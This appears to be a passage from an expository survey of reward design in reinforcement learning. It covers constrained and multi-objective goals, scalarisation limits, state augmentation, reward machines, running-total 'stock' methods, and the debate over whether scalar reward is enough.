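Miura proves that some set of rewards and thresholds can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable policy takes every action in every state exactly as often as an unacceptable one. This is possible because every deterministic policy lies at a corner of the shape formed by plotting how often policies take each action in each state. A corner is not a mixture of other points in the shape, so one reward with one threshold can cut it off. The designer therefore needs at most as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and often far fewer, because one cut can remove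 several corners.

The thresholds only separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, and they don't make the acceptable ones optimal. They also apply to averages, so they can allow randomized policies that no doctor would accept. Suppose the pill machine tosses a coin at the start of treatment and then gives either every pill or none. It averages 5 discounted pills and passes both thresholds, although every patient gets either an overdose or no treatment.

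### What a constraint gives up

Bowling and colleagues argue that goals with several objectives can conflict with the axioms of expected utility, and they use constrained goals to show how. Suppose a taxi firm wants to make as much profit as it can while arriving on time on average. It has three ways to make a trip:

| Trip | Profit | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | £2 | 1 minute early |
| Shared ride | £6 | 1 minute late |
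| Toll road | £0 | 3 minutes early |

The firm prefers the main road to the shared ride because the shared ride breaks the constraint. Each can be mixed with the toll road by tossing a coin. The main-road mixture averages £1 and 2 minutes early, while the shared-ride mixture averages £3 and 1 minute early. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the firm prefers the one with the shared ride. Mixing both options with the same alternative has reversed the firm's preference, which violates independence.

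Constraints can also violate continuity. Suppose two routes arrive exactly on time, one earning £2 and the other £1, and the firm prefers both to the shared ride, which arrives late. Continuity requires some gamble between the £2 route and the shared ride to be exactly as good as the £1 route. But any chance of the shared ride, however small, makes the gamble late on average, so the firm ranks every such gamble below the £1 route.

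A lexicographic rule satisfies independence but not continuity. The minimum rule, applied to averages, violates independence. It prefers the middle route to the north route, but when each is mixed evenly with the south route, the averages become (2, 7) for the middle mixture and (5, 5) for the north mixture, and the rule prefers the north mixture. Averaging combined returns satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Its problem is with the fifth axiom, as in the shoes example.

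A fixed price for lateness doesn't solve the taxi firm's problem. The firm's best plan is to share rides on 75 per cent of trips and take the toll road on the rest. On average, this earns £4.50 and arrives on time. If each minute is worth less than £1.50, an agent that maximises profit plus the value of time always shares, and is late. If a minute is worth more than that, it always takes the toll road and makes no profit. At exactly £1.50, shared rides and the toll road both score £4.50, so the best plan scores no higher than always sharing and being late. Bowling and colleagues credit Csaba Szepesvári with showing in 2020 that a weighted sum can't generally solve constrained problems.

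The violation of independence counts against either the goal or the axiom, depending on what the average covers. If it covers a single trip, the violation counts against the goal. Suppose the firm tosses a coin to choose between the shared ride and the toll road, and the coin selects the shared ride. The passenger will be late, and having had a chance of arriving early doesn't help them. The firm would also now prefer the main road, contrary to its plan.

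Over a thousand trips in a month, some arrivals actually are early, and they can offset the late ones in the firm's punctuality record, so how much one late trip matters depends on the others. Independence seemed to fail only because the example treated each trip as a complete outcome. If the outcome is the whole month's record, the firm can satisfy independence and continuity by maximising expected utility, with a large but finite penalty for a month that is late on average.

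### Searching with different weights

Designers often don't know in advance how they want to trade off objectives, so they train one policy for each of many weightings and choose among the results. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how many of the useful trade-offs this method finds. In one environment, a submarine looks for treasure and is penalised 1 point for every step, and the more valuable treasures are further away. The ten best trade-offs, one for each treasure, form the *Pareto front*, the set of options where improving one objective means giving up some of another.

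Shah and Jeewa compared three methods, averaging over ten trials:

| Method | Trade-offs found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums, with 11 weightings | 2 |
| Chebyshev rule, with 11 weightings | 3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 |

The Chebyshev rule is related to the minimum. It chooses the action whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. Pareto Q-learning learns a set of vectors at once, without using weights.

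The weighted sums found only the nearest and the most distant treasure, because the others have the same problem as the drone's middle route. With discounting, the extremes are worth about (1, −1) and (18.6, −8.6), and one of the treasures between them is worth (6.8, −7.5). Going for the most distant treasure in 85 per cent of runs and the nearest in the rest averages about (16, −7.5). A user who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by missing the treasure in between, but a user who can make only one dive may lose a lot.

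The Chebyshev rule can in principle find trade-offs that weighted sums miss, but Shah and Jeewa note that it isn't guaranteed to reach one. This is probably partly because the algorithm applies the rule to estimates of future rewards at each step and ignores rewards the agent has already received. In a second environment, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes from four rooms, weighted sums found 12 trade-offs and the Chebyshev rule found 9, according to the paper's table, though its text gives 14 and 11. Nobody knows how many exist there, and Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle the number of states. Both rules also lost some trade-offs during training that they had found earlier.

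### Cobb-Douglas utility for a walking robot

Kim and colleagues developed AETDICE, a method that learns nonlinear objectives from a fixed set of recorded runs. As in Bowling and colleagues, the reward for each step is the resulting change in utility, so the agent has to keep track of its totals. The method then estimates which recorded steps a better policy would take more often, and trains a policy to imitate those steps more.

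In one experiment, a simulated two-legged robot maximises what Kim and colleagues call a Cobb-Douglas utility,

vᵖ / c¹⁻ᵖ,

where v is its total reward for moving forward, c is the total effort of its joints, and p sets the balance between them. Unlike the product xy in economics, this formula divides one total by the other, so it measures progress per unit of effort. With p = 0.3, which favours saving effort, the robot learned to walk in a crouch and fell in 21.3 per cent of episodes. Kim and colleagues then added a term for keeping its body well away from the heights at which an episode ends, and falls dropped to 1.7 per cent.

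| Training | Efficiency, p = 0.3 | Falls, p = 0.3 | Efficiency, p = 0.7 | Falls, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all the recorded runs | 0.73 | 36.0% | 1.29 | 36.0% |
| An existing algorithm with the same changes in utility | 0.79 | 33.3% | 1.95 | 19.0% |
| AETDICE | 0.87 | 21.3% | 2.05 | 5.3% |
| AETDICE with the safety term | 0.95 | 1.7% | 1.10 | 1.0% |

With p = 0.3, the safety term also improved the efficiency score, so the robot trained for efficiency alone can't have learned the most efficient way to walk by that measure. One likely reason is that the test multiplied efficiency by the share of the episode completed before a fall. With p = 0.7, the safety term cut efficiency almost in half. The results are averages over three training runs, each with 100 test episodes. On another simulated robot with p = 0.3, the existing algorithm did slightly better than AETDICE (1.150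 against 1.143).

Even with the nonlinear rule, the designers had to notice the falls and include a safety term for them. They added this term to the efficiency term, so the two don't interact, and a robot can make up for a lower safety score with a higher efficiency score.

Tracking totals also increases the data a method needs. In a small grid with three objectives, 30 recorded runs covered only 32 per cent of the reachable combinations of position, time and totals. The way the agent moves doesn't depend on its totals, so Kim and colleagues could copy each recorded step to other possible totals. This raised coverage to 74 per cent. The learned policy then achieved 80 per cent of the possible improvement over random behaviour, up from 68 per cent.

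### Guarantees for concave objectives

*Concave-utility reinforcement learning* is a general way to combine averages. Its objective is a *concave* function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, meaning that a mixture of policies scores at least as high as the average of their separate scores. The minimum of several expected returns and the sum of their logarithms are both concave, but the maximum is not. Researchers also use concave objectives to make an agent explore widely or match how often an expert visits each state.

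No fixed reward can generally express such an objective, but an algorithm can use a reward that changes with the policy. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) calculate how much the objective would gain from taking each action slightly more often, and use these gains as a temporary reward. Suppose the drone maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two villages' average meals, and currently flies north on 80 per cent of days and south on the rest. The northern village averages 8 meals and the southern village 2, so an extra meal is worth 1/8 in the north and 1/2 in the south.

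| Current averages | Reward for north | Reward for south | Reward for middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| (5, 5) | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |

The drone therefore starts to fly south more often. When the averages reach (5, 5), north and south give the same reward and the middle route gives less, so the drone gains nothing by changing further. The best policy here is random, and Lin and colleagues note that this rules out standard methods that learn only the value of each action.

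Lin and colleagues prove how many runs their algorithms need to get within ε of the best possible score. If the algorithm collects new runs for every update, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many runs. If it reuses old runs, the number grows as 1/ε² and halving the error takes about four times as many, although an error that depends on the type of policy may remain. Both rates match those for ordinary rewards in similar settings. The proofs assume that a known set of features describes how the environment works. They apply to a policy that randomly picks one of the policies learned during training before each run, so they don't guarantee that every run will be balanced.

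The guarantees also leave out most interactions between objects. The objective must be a sum with one term per time step, and each term can depend only on what policies do at that step. Taking a left shoe at step 1 therefore can't raise the value of taking a right shoe at step 2. Within a step, the main version of the theory requires the gain from taking an action more often to depend only on how often the policy already takes it in that state. This is additive separability again, applied to frequencies, and it allows satiation but not complementarity. Lin and colleagues can relax this condition to let each gain depend on a limited number of other frequencies. The minimum rule still doesn't qualify, because the theory requires a smooth objective and the minimum has a kink where the two returns are equal.

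## Keeping one number by recording the past in the state

The corridor agent gets the medicines wrong because its state is only the room number. The designer can fix this by adding an *inventory*, a record of what the agent already carries, to the state. Room 2 then becomes two states, one with the first medicine in the inventory and one without it. Researchers call this *state augmentation*. With the inventory added, a single Markov reward can express all three examples exactly.

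### Paying for changes in utility

Without discounting, the designer can use Bowling and colleagues' recipe and reward each step with the resulting change in utility, u(after) − u(before). The intermediate utilities cancel in the sum, so the return is the utility of the final bundle. In general, the state must record the whole history, but in the corridor only the objects matter, so the inventory is enough.

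The table shows the rewards for taking an object. Leaving one always earns 0.

| State | Shoes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Room 2, carrying nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Room 2, carrying the first object | 1 | −1 |

*Dynamic programming* can find the best policy by starting from the last room and working backwards. In room 2, an agent with the first medicine does best to leave the second and earn 0, and an agent without the first does best to take the second and earn 1. In room 1, taking the medicine therefore leads to a total of 1 + 0, and leaving it leads to 0 + 1. The two acceptable plans each score 1, while taking both medicines or neither scores 0. With the shoes, taking the left one earns nothing immediately, but the agent still takes it because taking the right one will then earn 1.

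This reward also ranks gambles and imperfect policies correctly, because the average return equals the expected utility. It satisfies temporal γ-indifference because taking the second medicine is now a different transition depending on whether the first is already in the bag.

### Discounting, and paying once at the end

With a discount of 0.9, the changes in utility no longer cancel. Taking both medicines earns 1 and then −1, which makes 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 instead of 0. In effect, the agent gets 0.1 for having held a single medicine for one step. The designer can restore the cancellation by discounting the later utility within each reward:

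γu(after) − u(before).

After T steps, the return is γᵀ times the final utility, minus the starting utility. In the corridor, taking the first medicine now earns 0.9 and leaving the second earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, for a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.81. Taking both earns 0.9 and then −1, for a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. Every episode lasts two steps, so every bundle's return is 0.81 times its utility, and the returns rank the bundles correctly.

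If episodes differ in length, the return also depends on when they end. A pair of shoes worth 1 after ten steps counts for 0.35, less than the 0.41 from a single shoe worth 0.5 after two steps. If a bundle has negative utility, the agent gets a higher return by ending the episode later. A designer who cares only about the final bundle should therefore leave out the discount if the task allows it.

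The designer can also give no reward until the episode ends, then give a reward equal to the utility of the final bundle. Without discounting, every run has the same return as before. The inventory still has to be in the state because the final reward depends on it and the agent needs it to decide whether to refuse the second medicine.

A single late reward is harder to learn from, because the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions led to it. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes this problem in an augmented-state method for avoiding bad outcomes. A theorem that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 lets a designer choose any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward without changing which policies are best, as *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) explains.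 If Φ is the utility of the inventory, and 0 once the episode is over, adding this term to an undiscounted reward at the end gives exactly the reward for changes in utility. The two designs have the same best policies, but the agent gets feedback sooner with the second.

Researchers also record the past in the state to handle constraints. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), the state tracks how much of a safety allowance the agent has used, and the method adjusts the task's own reward at each step by the change in a penalty that depends on this record. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues gave an infinite penalty as soon as the agent broke the constraint. The newer adjustments are bounded, and the paper's proofs rely on the fact that their sum telescopes.

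### How large the record gets

If an agent can hold from 0 to n units of each of k goods, there are (n + 1)ᵏ possible inventories. With up to nine units of each, two goods give 100 inventories and ten goods give 10 billion. The agent may also hold each inventory in every location, which multiplies the number of states by the number of locations. On a grid of 400 cells, ten objects that the agent can have or lack produce 409,600 states. An agent that learns a separate value for each state would have to visit all of them, most many times.

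Many goals need a smaller record. An agent that collects pairs of shoes only needs to know how many more left shoes than right ones it has. A left shoe completes a pair if the agent has spare right shoes and otherwise adds nothing yet. With up to nine shoes of each kind, this takes 19 values instead of the 100 needed to record both counts. For the books, a yes or no is enough. But for ten different titles, with a second copy of any title worthless, the agent needs ten such answers, which have 1,024 combinations. So a utility function that is short to write down can still need a large state.

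### Reward machines

A *reward machine* records only the distinctions that a goal needs. It has a finite number of internal states and moves between them when certain events occur, and its current state determines the agent's reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example of a goal with complementary parts, in which an agent must bring both coffee and mail to an office. The table shows how events change the machine's state.

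| Machine state | Agent gets coffee | Agent gets mail | Agent reaches office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Has coffee | Has mail | No change |
| Has coffee | No change | Has both | No change |
| Has mail | Has both | No change | No change |
| Has both | No change | No change | Reward of 1, task ends |

If the state is only the agent's location, the reward for entering the office is not Markov, because it is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. It becomes Markov when the state also includes the machine's state. Any standard learning algorithm can then handle the task.

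An agent that knows the machine can also learn faster. An ordinary learner that walks into the office with nothing finds out only that this earns nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues have the agent also calculate what the same step would have earned in each of the machine's other states, so it learns that arriving with both items earns 1. They prove that this method still finds the best policy if the agent keeps a table of values and tries every action in every state often enough.

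Another of their methods trains a separate policy for each change in the machine's state, such as getting the coffee. It often learns quickly but can settle on a worse route, because rewarding each stage separately leaves out how one stage affects the next. For example, the policy for getting coffee goes to the nearest coffee station, even if a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.

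A reward machine can't count without limit, because it has finitely many states. If a bag holds ten shoes, 21 states can track the surplus of left shoes, but no finite number is enough for a bag of unlimited size. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the machine. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that two counters make such a machine as powerful as any computer, and proposes a more modest extension with a stack, a memory that gives access only to its latest entry. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses noisy rewards, which an ordinary reward machine can't represent because it always gives the same reward for the same events.

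Someone also has to write the reward machine. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, to turn a plain-language description of the task into a reward machine. This could help designers who would not have thought of an interaction, provided that the description mentions it or the model can infer it.

### Keeping a running total

The record can also be of past rewards instead of objects. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a quantity called *stock* to the state. It starts at a value that the user chooses, and after each reward it becomes

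new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ.

Without discounting, the stock is the starting value plus all rewards so far. With discounting, dividing by the discount factor γ keeps past and future rewards comparable. If γ = 0.5, a reward of 2 now counts as much as a reward of 4 at the next step, so a reward of 2 raises the stock from 0 to 4.

The agent then maximises the expected value of some function f of the starting stock plus the return. Suppose each apple earns 1, there is no discounting, the starting stock is −3, and f(x) = −|x|, which is highest when the total is zero. The agent does best by collecting exactly three apples. If the user starts the same trained agent at −2, it collects two. No fixed reward per apple can express either goal.

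Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced stock in 2011 for an objective that depends only on the worst outcomes. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that the best action could in principle depend on the entire history, and there are far too many such policies to search, but Bäuerle and Ott showed that it is enough to search policies based on the state and the stock.

Stock can be a vector, with one total for each objective. Ávila Pires and colleagues use this to model *homeostatic regulation*, in which an animal tries to keep quantities such as food and water near a target. The stock starts at minus the target, and the agent tries to keep the distance between its totals and the target small. Whether the needs interact depends on how one measures distance. Suppose the animal is 3 units short of food. If it has enough water, one unit of food reduces the straight-line distance from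 3 to 2. If it is also 4 units short of water, the same food reduces the distance only from 5 to 4.47, so food and water are complements. If the penalty is the squared distance, the food reduces it by 5 in both cases, so there is no interaction. Ávila Pires and colleagues also describe a version that penalises only shortages, because an animal that has eaten too much doesn't try to make itself hungry.

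They prove that an ordinary reward, based on the change in f, can express such goals. When there is discounting, f must meet the condition

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

for every stock c and some fixed α. This means that shrinking all the totals by the discount must shrink all utilities, measured from f(0), by a common factor. The minimum rule passes, since halving both totals halves the smaller one. The medicines fail if the stock is the number taken. With γ = 0.5, shrinking the total from 2 to 1 turns an outcome worth 0 into one worth 1, and no α can do that. An inventory that counts the medicines without discounting avoids the problem.

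### Goals that no expected return can express

Suppose a designer wants certainty that the return will not be negative. A policy scores 1 if a negative return is impossible and 0 otherwise, so a one-in-a-million chance of a small loss is as bad as a certain loss. No expected utility can rank policies this way, because expected utility changes gradually as the chance of a loss shrinks. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward defined on the state and stock can reproduce such an objective, so ordinary dynamic programming cannot optimize it through a designed reward.

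They can still optimise it with *distributional* dynamic programming, which keeps the probabilities of all possible future returns instead of just their average. This works when the task has a fixed maximum length and no discounting. For endless discounted tasks, their guarantees cover only expected utilities, and they don't know whether the method works for other objectives.

Even the distributional method works only if a policy that is at least as good as another from every starting point is still at least as good when the starting point is chosen at random. Suppose the goal is for the return to be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Always getting 0 and always getting 1 are equally far from that goal, but an even mixture of them meets it. The method can't optimise this objective, for much the same reason that a weighted sum can't represent a preference for tossing a coin between the two villages.

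### Experiments on a grid and in Pong

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a neural-network agent, DηN, that receives the stock as an extra input. In one test on a 16-cell grid, one corner gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1, and the user asked for a particular total. For requests from −8 to 7, the average return over 30 training runs was within 0.15 of the request. In another test, with a discount of 0.5 and only a positive reward available, the agent produced smaller returns by waiting until discounting had reduced the reward enough.

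They also asked for particular scores in the video game Pong, which required the agent to win some points and deliberately lose others. The scores are discounted and averaged over 12 training runs.

| Requested | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 2.26 | 1.90 | 0.88 | −0.23 | −1.03 | −2.06 | −3.97 |

Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the agent missed the target of 4 because its training data contained too few games with high scores. They cut games to 25 seconds because discounting made later points almost irrelevant. A point counts for about 0.32 after 25 seconds and 0.07 after a minute. The Pong agent learned to produce the scores only when it also trained on recorded steps replayed with other values of the stock, much as Toro Icarte and colleagues replay a step with other machine states.

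The agent did less well in other tests. In a risk-averse task, errors in its estimates sometimes made every action look equally good, so it moved at random. Repeated division by the discount made its negative stock grow until no future reward could make up for it. In a task with two objectives, the agent had to finish quickly without losing more than a set amount of reward. With a limit of 6, the best route took three steps and lost 5.98, but the agent averaged 4.93 steps because it usually took a safer detour.

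The two-objective task did not test interactions between objectives, because its utility is a sum of one term for each. DηN estimates the probabilities of each objective's return separately, which is enough for a sum. With the shoes, however, separate estimates can't distinguish the lottery over both shoes or neither from the lottery over one or the other. Ávila Pires and colleagues say utilities that can't be split into one term per objective need estimates of the joint probabilities.

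### Objectives with different discounts

Memory can be necessary even when objectives do not interact. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted returns:

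| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each objective and their combination follow expected utility and are dynamically consistent, so that later choices match earlier plans. Suppose also that the combination is indifferent whenever every objective is. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the combination is a weighted sum. If its weights cannot depend on the past, the objectives must all have the same discount. This is because each day multiplies the value of future play by 0.5 and the value of future work by 0.9, so the balance between them shifts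 even if the state does not.

Pitis's remedy is to record that shift in the state as one number for each objective, starting at 1. Each step multiplies this number by the objective's own discount divided by the combination's discount. If the combination's discount is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls to 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 on the second day. Play is then worth 0.28, less than the 0.3 from work, so the agent keeps to its plan. These two numbers are enough, so the state needs no record of every day so far. Pitis leaves open what discount the combination should have, and considers this a question about values that the mathematics does not determine.

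The drawback of perfect consistency is that the agent follows its first-day preferences on every later day. Pitis therefore suggests *historical discounting*, which gradually moves the weights back towards current preferences. In an example where the agent comes to value occasional play, full consistency makes it play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.2 by the first day's standards. If the weights move 10 per cent towards current preferences at each step, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is still worth 3.105 by the same standards.

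### Rewards after deployment

An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards after training, because its policy depends only on the state. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that this changes when the state includes past rewards. Even an agent that has stopped learning must then keep receiving rewards to update its record of them.

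In their example, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The utility is the smaller of the two totals. If the agent's choice can depend on the first reward, it picks the other one and always scores 4. Otherwise it picks the other one only half the time and averages 2.

Providing rewards after training is easy in a video game, but it may be impractical for a robot that folds clothes. Its trainers may have measured its success with thermal cameras, motion-capture equipment and accelerometers that its users won't have. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. But such a model predicts the average reward, which is (2, 2) for the first step above, so the agent can't tell from the prediction which reward it actually received.

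If rewards will be missing later, the best policy may be different. Suppose the agent can also choose a safe route that always gives a total reward of (3, 3). With real rewards, it should take the risky route and score 4. But the risky route averages only 2 with predicted rewards, so the safe route is better, with a score of 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the predictions during training as well, so that the agent learns to choose the safe route.

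An agent may not need a record of past rewards if nothing in the environment is random, since it will always have collected the same rewards when it reaches a given state, or if the only rewards come at the end. An agent can also do without a reward signal if it can see its inventory directly, such as the shoes in its bag. A reward machine needs no reward signal either, but it must detect its events, so the office robot must still be able to tell whether it has picked up the mail.

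### Valuing all the visited states together

When the record would be too large, a designer can keep the non-additive goal and accept an approximate solution. In *Global Reinforcement Learning*, De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024) give one score to the whole set of states an agent visits and the times of the visits. The score can be submodular, as when a robot's nearby measurements repeat much of the same information. It can be supermodular, as when a route earns a reward only if it reaches every goal. It can also be a sum of both kinds, which in principle covers any score.

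Their algorithm turns the problem into a series of ordinary ones. It starts from some route and builds an additive reward that gives this route its true score and every other route at most its true score. It then finds the best route for that reward, builds a new reward around that route, and repeats. If nothing is random, the true score never falls from one round to the next.

If the current route takes only the first medicine, the additive reward is 1 for the first medicine and −1 for the second, which correctly favours keeping to that route. For the shoes, though, the result depends on the starting route. If that route takes neither shoe, each shoe alone adds nothing, so both get a reward of 0, which doesn't favour picking up either. If it takes both, dropping either one would lose 1, so the algorithm keeps the pair.

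De Santi and colleagues prove how close the first round must come to the best possible score. Their guarantees apply when adding a state never lowers the score, and depend on *curvature*, which measures how much other states can change what one state adds. For submodular scores, curvature is 1 minus the smallest ratio of what a state adds when it is added last to what it is worth alone. For supermodular scores, the ratio is inverted. The table applies their results to small examples.

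| Example | Curvature | Guaranteed share of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Two apples, worth 1 and then 0.41 | 0.59 | 41% |
| Two copies of a book | 1 | None |
| Two objects worth 1 each and 2.25 together | 0.2 | 55% |
| Shoes worth 0.1 each and 1 together | 0.89 | None |
| Shoes worth nothing alone | 1 | None |
| Medicines | Not covered | None |

For supermodular scores, the guarantee disappears once curvature exceeds about 0.38. De Santi and colleagues also prove that, at every level of supermodular curvature, there are tasks for which no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than (1 − curvature) times the best possible score, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit falls as complementarity gets stronger.

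In practice, the algorithm often did better than its guarantees. De Santi and colleagues tested it on a grid of 400 cells, with 20 runs per task. They compared it with the best policy for a reward that added up the value of each cell. One task rewarded covering a wide area and visiting cells that belonged together, and the agent had a 10 per cent chance of slipping to a random neighbouring cell. Curvature was 1, so the algorithm had no guarantee, but it clearly beat the additive policy. When the agent could not slip, the algorithm found the best possible route.

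These experiments assume the algorithm knows the rules of the environment and the scoring function. The policy it produces depends only on the agent's location and the time, which keeps the policy small but prevents it from responding to what the agent happens to find. Suppose an agent finds either a left or a right shoe, with equal chances, and then reaches a shelf where it can take one more shoe of either kind. A policy that depends only on location and time completes the pair half the time, while one that also depends on the agent's inventory always does.

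## The dispute over whether scalar reward is enough

The limits of a single reward also matter to a wider argument about how to build intelligent machines. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. They argued that succeeding in a complex environment requires many abilities. To stay fed, for example, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. An agent that learned to maximise reward in such an environment would therefore acquire perception, memory, planning and perhaps even language.

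They expect this to work for many different rewards. Even an agent rewarded with +1 for each round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Their evidence from AI includes AlphaZero, a program that discovered new opening sequences in Go while learning from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

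Silver and colleagues distinguish this claim from the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can express every goal. Their claim is about which abilities an agent develops by pursuing one goal. Doina Precup co-wrote both this paper and Abel and colleagues' proof, from the same year, that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. The two papers' claims are compatible, because an agent could become intelligent by pursuing one reward even if no reward expresses certain other goals.

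### The case for a vector

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. But they argue that it is inadequate for other parts of intelligence and undesirable for building general AI, and that agents should receive a vector reward instead. In a shorter post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, three of them (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley) apply the argument to AI that serves human interests. They recall that Sutton replied to their 2015 talk on the subject that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

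Their premises concern several different things:

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums miss some good trade-offs, and no single number can represent a lexicographic order | What can be expressed |
| A scalar reward is just a vector reward with one component | What can be expressed |
| Animals have many separate objectives | How natural intelligence works |
| An agent that sees only a total can't adapt quickly when people's priorities change | Changing priorities |
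| An agent that sees only a total can't explain its trade-offs | Transparency |
| Unlimited pursuit of a simple reward is dangerous | Safety |
| Several rewards are easier to specify correctly than one that covers everything | Safety |

Only the premises about expression could show that a scalar reward is insufficient in principle. The premises about priorities, transparency and safety could be true even if a scalar reward can express every goal a designer has.

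### What the scalar side can express

Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues take this to mean weighted sums, which can't select options like the relief drone's middle route. Skalse and Abate's theorem supports Vamplew and colleagues if the state is fixed and the reward must be Markov.

But the framework in *Reward is enough* is broader than that. The reward is part of what the agent observes, and the environment's output can depend on the entire history. The environment could therefore give a reward equal to each change in utility, as it can when the state includes an inventory, and a plain sum of rewards would then represent the goals involving the shoes, the medicines and the books.

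Silver and colleagues also say that, in principle, one can encode any behaviour by choosing a reward that induces it, and they cite Debreu's 1954 theorem. That theorem assigns each bundle one number, but it doesn't show that separate rewards for the parts will add up to that number. Their claim therefore depends on letting rewards vary with the history.

Even a scalar reward that can depend on the whole history can't give one objective absolute priority over another when the agent has to weigh gambles. It also can't represent a preference for tossing a coin to decide which of two villages to serve over always serving the same one. Vamplew and colleagues make the second point in their post, noting that an agent given a single reward that already combines the objectives can maximise the average of combined returns but not a combination of average returns. Vector rewards that can be combined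 by any rule therefore cover more goals. The extra goals violate the axioms of expected utility, but goods can complement or exclude one another without violating those axioms.

Each side also says that its own problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case and expect a general method for maximising reward to cover it. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards. Both can be right, because each problem can be rewritten as the other. A scalar reward is a vector of length one, and a designer can turn a vector problem into a scalar one by including each objective's running total in the state, provided that the rule for combining objectives applies to each run's totals.

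The conversion can slow learning by delaying reward. Vamplew and colleagues illustrate this with a goal of maximising one objective while reaching a threshold on another. The agent may reach the threshold and later fall below it, so they assume it gets no reward until the end of the episode. They add that if the agent must track the separate totals anyway, it might as well learn from them directly. The designer can instead reward changes in utility as they occur, as with the medicines, but this gives the agent little guidance if utility stays flat until it crosses the threshold.

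### Who fixes the trade-offs, and when

With a scalar reward, the designer has to settle every trade-off before training, including how each one varies with circumstances. Suppose a cleaning robot can work in two ways, scored for speed and quietness:

| Method | Speed | Quietness | Total with equal weights | Total if quietness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Gentle | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

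A robot trained on the equal-weight totals has learned only that the methods are worth 10 and 9. If its owners have a baby and start to care twice as much about noise, it can't work out the new totals from those two numbers. A robot that learned the separate scores can switch to the gentle method at once. Vamplew and colleagues recommend learning good policies for many possible rules in advance, so that an overseer can change the rule without retraining the agent. In their post, they cite climate change, animal rights and public health as issues on which people's preferences have shifted quickly.

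The designer of a scalar agent could prepare for such changes too, by including the weights in the state and training the agent under many weights. This works only for changes the designer foresaw, but a vector has a similar limitation. If the owners start to worry about damage to the carpet and no component measures it, changing the rule won't help. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a new objective may require changes to the system itself. They also acknowledge that learning from vectors generally takes more computation, and that the amount grows with the number of objectives.

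Separate scores also help people understand a decision. A robot could report that going left took a few seconds longer but halved the risk of hitting someone, which a single total can't show. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent could also detect when it faces an unfamiliar trade-off. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could ask a person what to do, or shut down if nobody is available.

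These benefits come from keeping the components separate, and they don't require a nonlinear rule. An agent can predict the return on each objective, add up the predictions to choose an action, and still report them individually. Keeping the components separate also doesn't settle how to combine them. Vamplew and colleagues want someone other than the engineers, who are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers, to choose the rule. That division of labour is reasonable, but whoever chooses the rule still has to know about interactions such as the one between the two medicines.

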